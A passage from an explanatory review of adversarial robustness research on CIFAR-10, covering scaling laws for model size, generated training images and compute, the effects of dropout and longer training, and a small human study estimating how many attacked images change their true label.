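where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. The loss combines performance with and without an attack. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better images reduce both B and E.

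With high-quality images, the best use of extra computation is to increase the number of parameters and the number of images at about the same rate, so four times as much computation means about twice as many of each. With the lowest-quality images, one of the fits instead gives about 2.7 times as many parameters and 1.5 times as many images for the same increase in computation, because adding poor images helps less.

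Larger networks are usually more robust, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes the same trend on ImageNet. But size alone explains little of the progress on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues' network with 267 million parameters had robust accuracy only 2.7 percentage points higher than their network with 36 million. Bartoldson and colleagues showed that a network can also be too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same computation as the 2023 result, they trained a network less than a third of the size on more images, some of higher quality, and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%.

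Optimisation could be at fault in two ways. Training might fail to find a network that is robust even on the training images, but the early CIFAR-10 results largely rule this out, since those networks were robust on nearly all of their training images. Training might also find a network that is robust on those images but generalises badly. Yang and colleagues tested a common remedy for this second problem, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, dropout reduced the gap between robust training and test accuracy from 43 points to 26. Most of the reduction came from a worse fit to the training images, where robust accuracy fell from 91% to 79%, while robust test accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. With two other training methods, dropout also narrowed the gap, but robust test accuracy fell slightly.

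Wu and colleagues found that longer training increased robust accuracy when they used 50 million generated images. Training one network three times as long on the same images raised its robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5%, and training a larger network five times as long raised it from 72.2% to about 75%. The amount of computation therefore matters even when the set of images stays the same. When data are scarce, longer training can instead cause overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images may start to fall while the network is still improving on its training images. A large set of generated images makes it possible to use more computation without overfitting.

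### Changes that people notice

Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. They suspected that some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

To check, the researchers took the 2,629 test images on which an attack had fooled their best network. Three of them classified the attacked versions, as did OpenAI's GPT-4 model. On average, the three people classified about 64% of these images correctly, roughly 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the originals. If they had also classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

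The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most participants chose the same wrong label as the network, as if the attack had changed the object in the image. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

Invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, and the network failed on 26.3%. Changes that people notice therefore account for a little over a quarter of its failures. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people. The study was small, and its participants were not independent. They also misidentified roughly one in nine of the original images, so some of the invalid images may have been hard to recognise before the attack.

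If people are right about the invalid images, the true label is less stable than the distances between classes suggest. Yang and colleagues found that no CIFAR-10 training image is within 0.212 of one from another class, but they measured only existing photographs. An adversary can create new images, and a change of 0.031 is sometimes enough to make a horse look like something else.

How much this matters depends on the definition of robust error. The benchmark uses the constant-in-the-ball definition, under which a classifier could in principle score well above 90% by keeping the original labels, even where people would disagree with them, because the classes are so far apart. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the classifier would have to change its answer whenever people changed theirs.

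The 90% limit is thus a forecast for networks trained in a particular way, and it rests on a long extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as they used to train their best network. Their formulas also describe only WideResNets. The vision transformer of 2025 was more robust than their best network, although it trained on a sixth as many different generated images, of slightly lower quality.
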